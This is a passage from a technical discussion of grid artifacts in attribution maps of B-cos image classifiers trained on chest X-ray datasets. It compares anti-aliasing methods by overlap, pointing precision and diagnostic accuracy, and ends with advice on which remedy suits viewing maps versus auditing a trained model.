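| RSNA, ResNet50 | 74.8, 79.2, 77.5 | 4.7, 10.6, 9.6 | 24.1, 20.1, 21.1 |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 79.9, 80.7, 80.2 | 1.4, 2.1, 2.0 | 18.6, 20.1, 21.9 |
| VinBigData, ResNet50 | 38.6, 37.3, 37.0 | 2.3, 5.4, 5.2 | 9.4, 9.0, 9.9 |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-tiny | 47.6, 42.1, 33.4 | 2.3, 4.6, 2.3 | 12.3, 14.6, 11.4 |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-base | 44.8, 40.7, 31.5 | 1.6, 4.6, 2.8 | 13.2, 16.2, 13.4 |

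The visible grids disappeared, and BlurPool raised the overlap in every row. Arya and colleagues also report a significant gain for ASAP in every comparison, but ASAP's average for ConvNeXt-tiny is the same as standard B-cos's.

Part of the gain in overlap may come from filling the gaps in the grid, which raises the score without moving the highlighted region. If a grid leaves only one pixel in four highlighted, the overlap cannot exceed 25% even when every highlighted pixel lies inside the box. Pointing precision does not have this bias, and for ResNet50 on RSNA it fell while overlap doubled. The new maps covered more of the box but also placed a larger share of their attribution outside it.

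That fall may depend on the training method. An earlier version of the study used FrequencyLowCut pooling instead of ASAP and reported that pointing precision on the pneumonia images rose from 11% to 28% without altered training images. With altered images and more frequent sampling of the rarer class, it rose from 15% to 21%.

The overlaps remain low even after the improvement. On RSNA, Grad-CAM reached 18.7% with an ordinary ConvNeXt-base, compared with about 2% for the anti-aliased B-cos maps, although Grad-CAM's pointing precision was lower. This limits the claim that the B-cos maps locate disease better than methods applied after training. It doesn't mean that Grad-CAM describes its model better, because overlap tends to favour broad, smooth regions.

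Anti-aliasing also worsened some diagnostic results. On RSNA, the ordinary ResNet50 was 83.5% accurate. The standard B-cos version reached 80.5%, which fell to 79.2% with BlurPool and 79.9% with ASAP. On VinBigData, ASAP lowered the recall of both B-cos ConvNeXt networks by more than 13 percentage points, to well below that of the ordinary versions. When Arya and colleagues trained B-cos networks on ImageNet from scratch, anti-aliasing lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points, though they ran each network only once. Zhang's gains for ordinary networks therefore do not always extend to B-cos networks.

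### Choosing a remedy

For viewing a map, the mildest method that removes the known pattern is usually best. Noise averaging suits speckle, and a box filter as wide as the cumulative stride suits a fine grid. Both can be used together if the attributions keep their signs until both steps are done. For hidden layers or coarse grids, averaging in the backward pass keeps more detail than a wide blur, but the resulting displacement should be corrected. The caption should name the filter, because readers cannot tell by looking whether a smooth map has been filtered.

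Someone auditing a fixed model needs the raw signed gradient, because the sensitivity that a remedy hides may be what they are looking for. A smoothed map can help find the relevant region, but it cannot show that the model ignores fine patterns. Testing that requires adding such patterns to the image. Bilinear replacements are also unsuitable as the main evidence, even if their accuracy closely matches the original's, because their maps explain the replacement network, not the audited model.

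BlurPool, Fourier-domain downsampling and smoothed ReLUs make most sense when someone is about to train a model anyway and people will regularly read its attribution maps. The new network needs its own accuracy tests, and recall tests where missed cases matter. Its maps can explain its own decisions, but not those an earlier model has already made.
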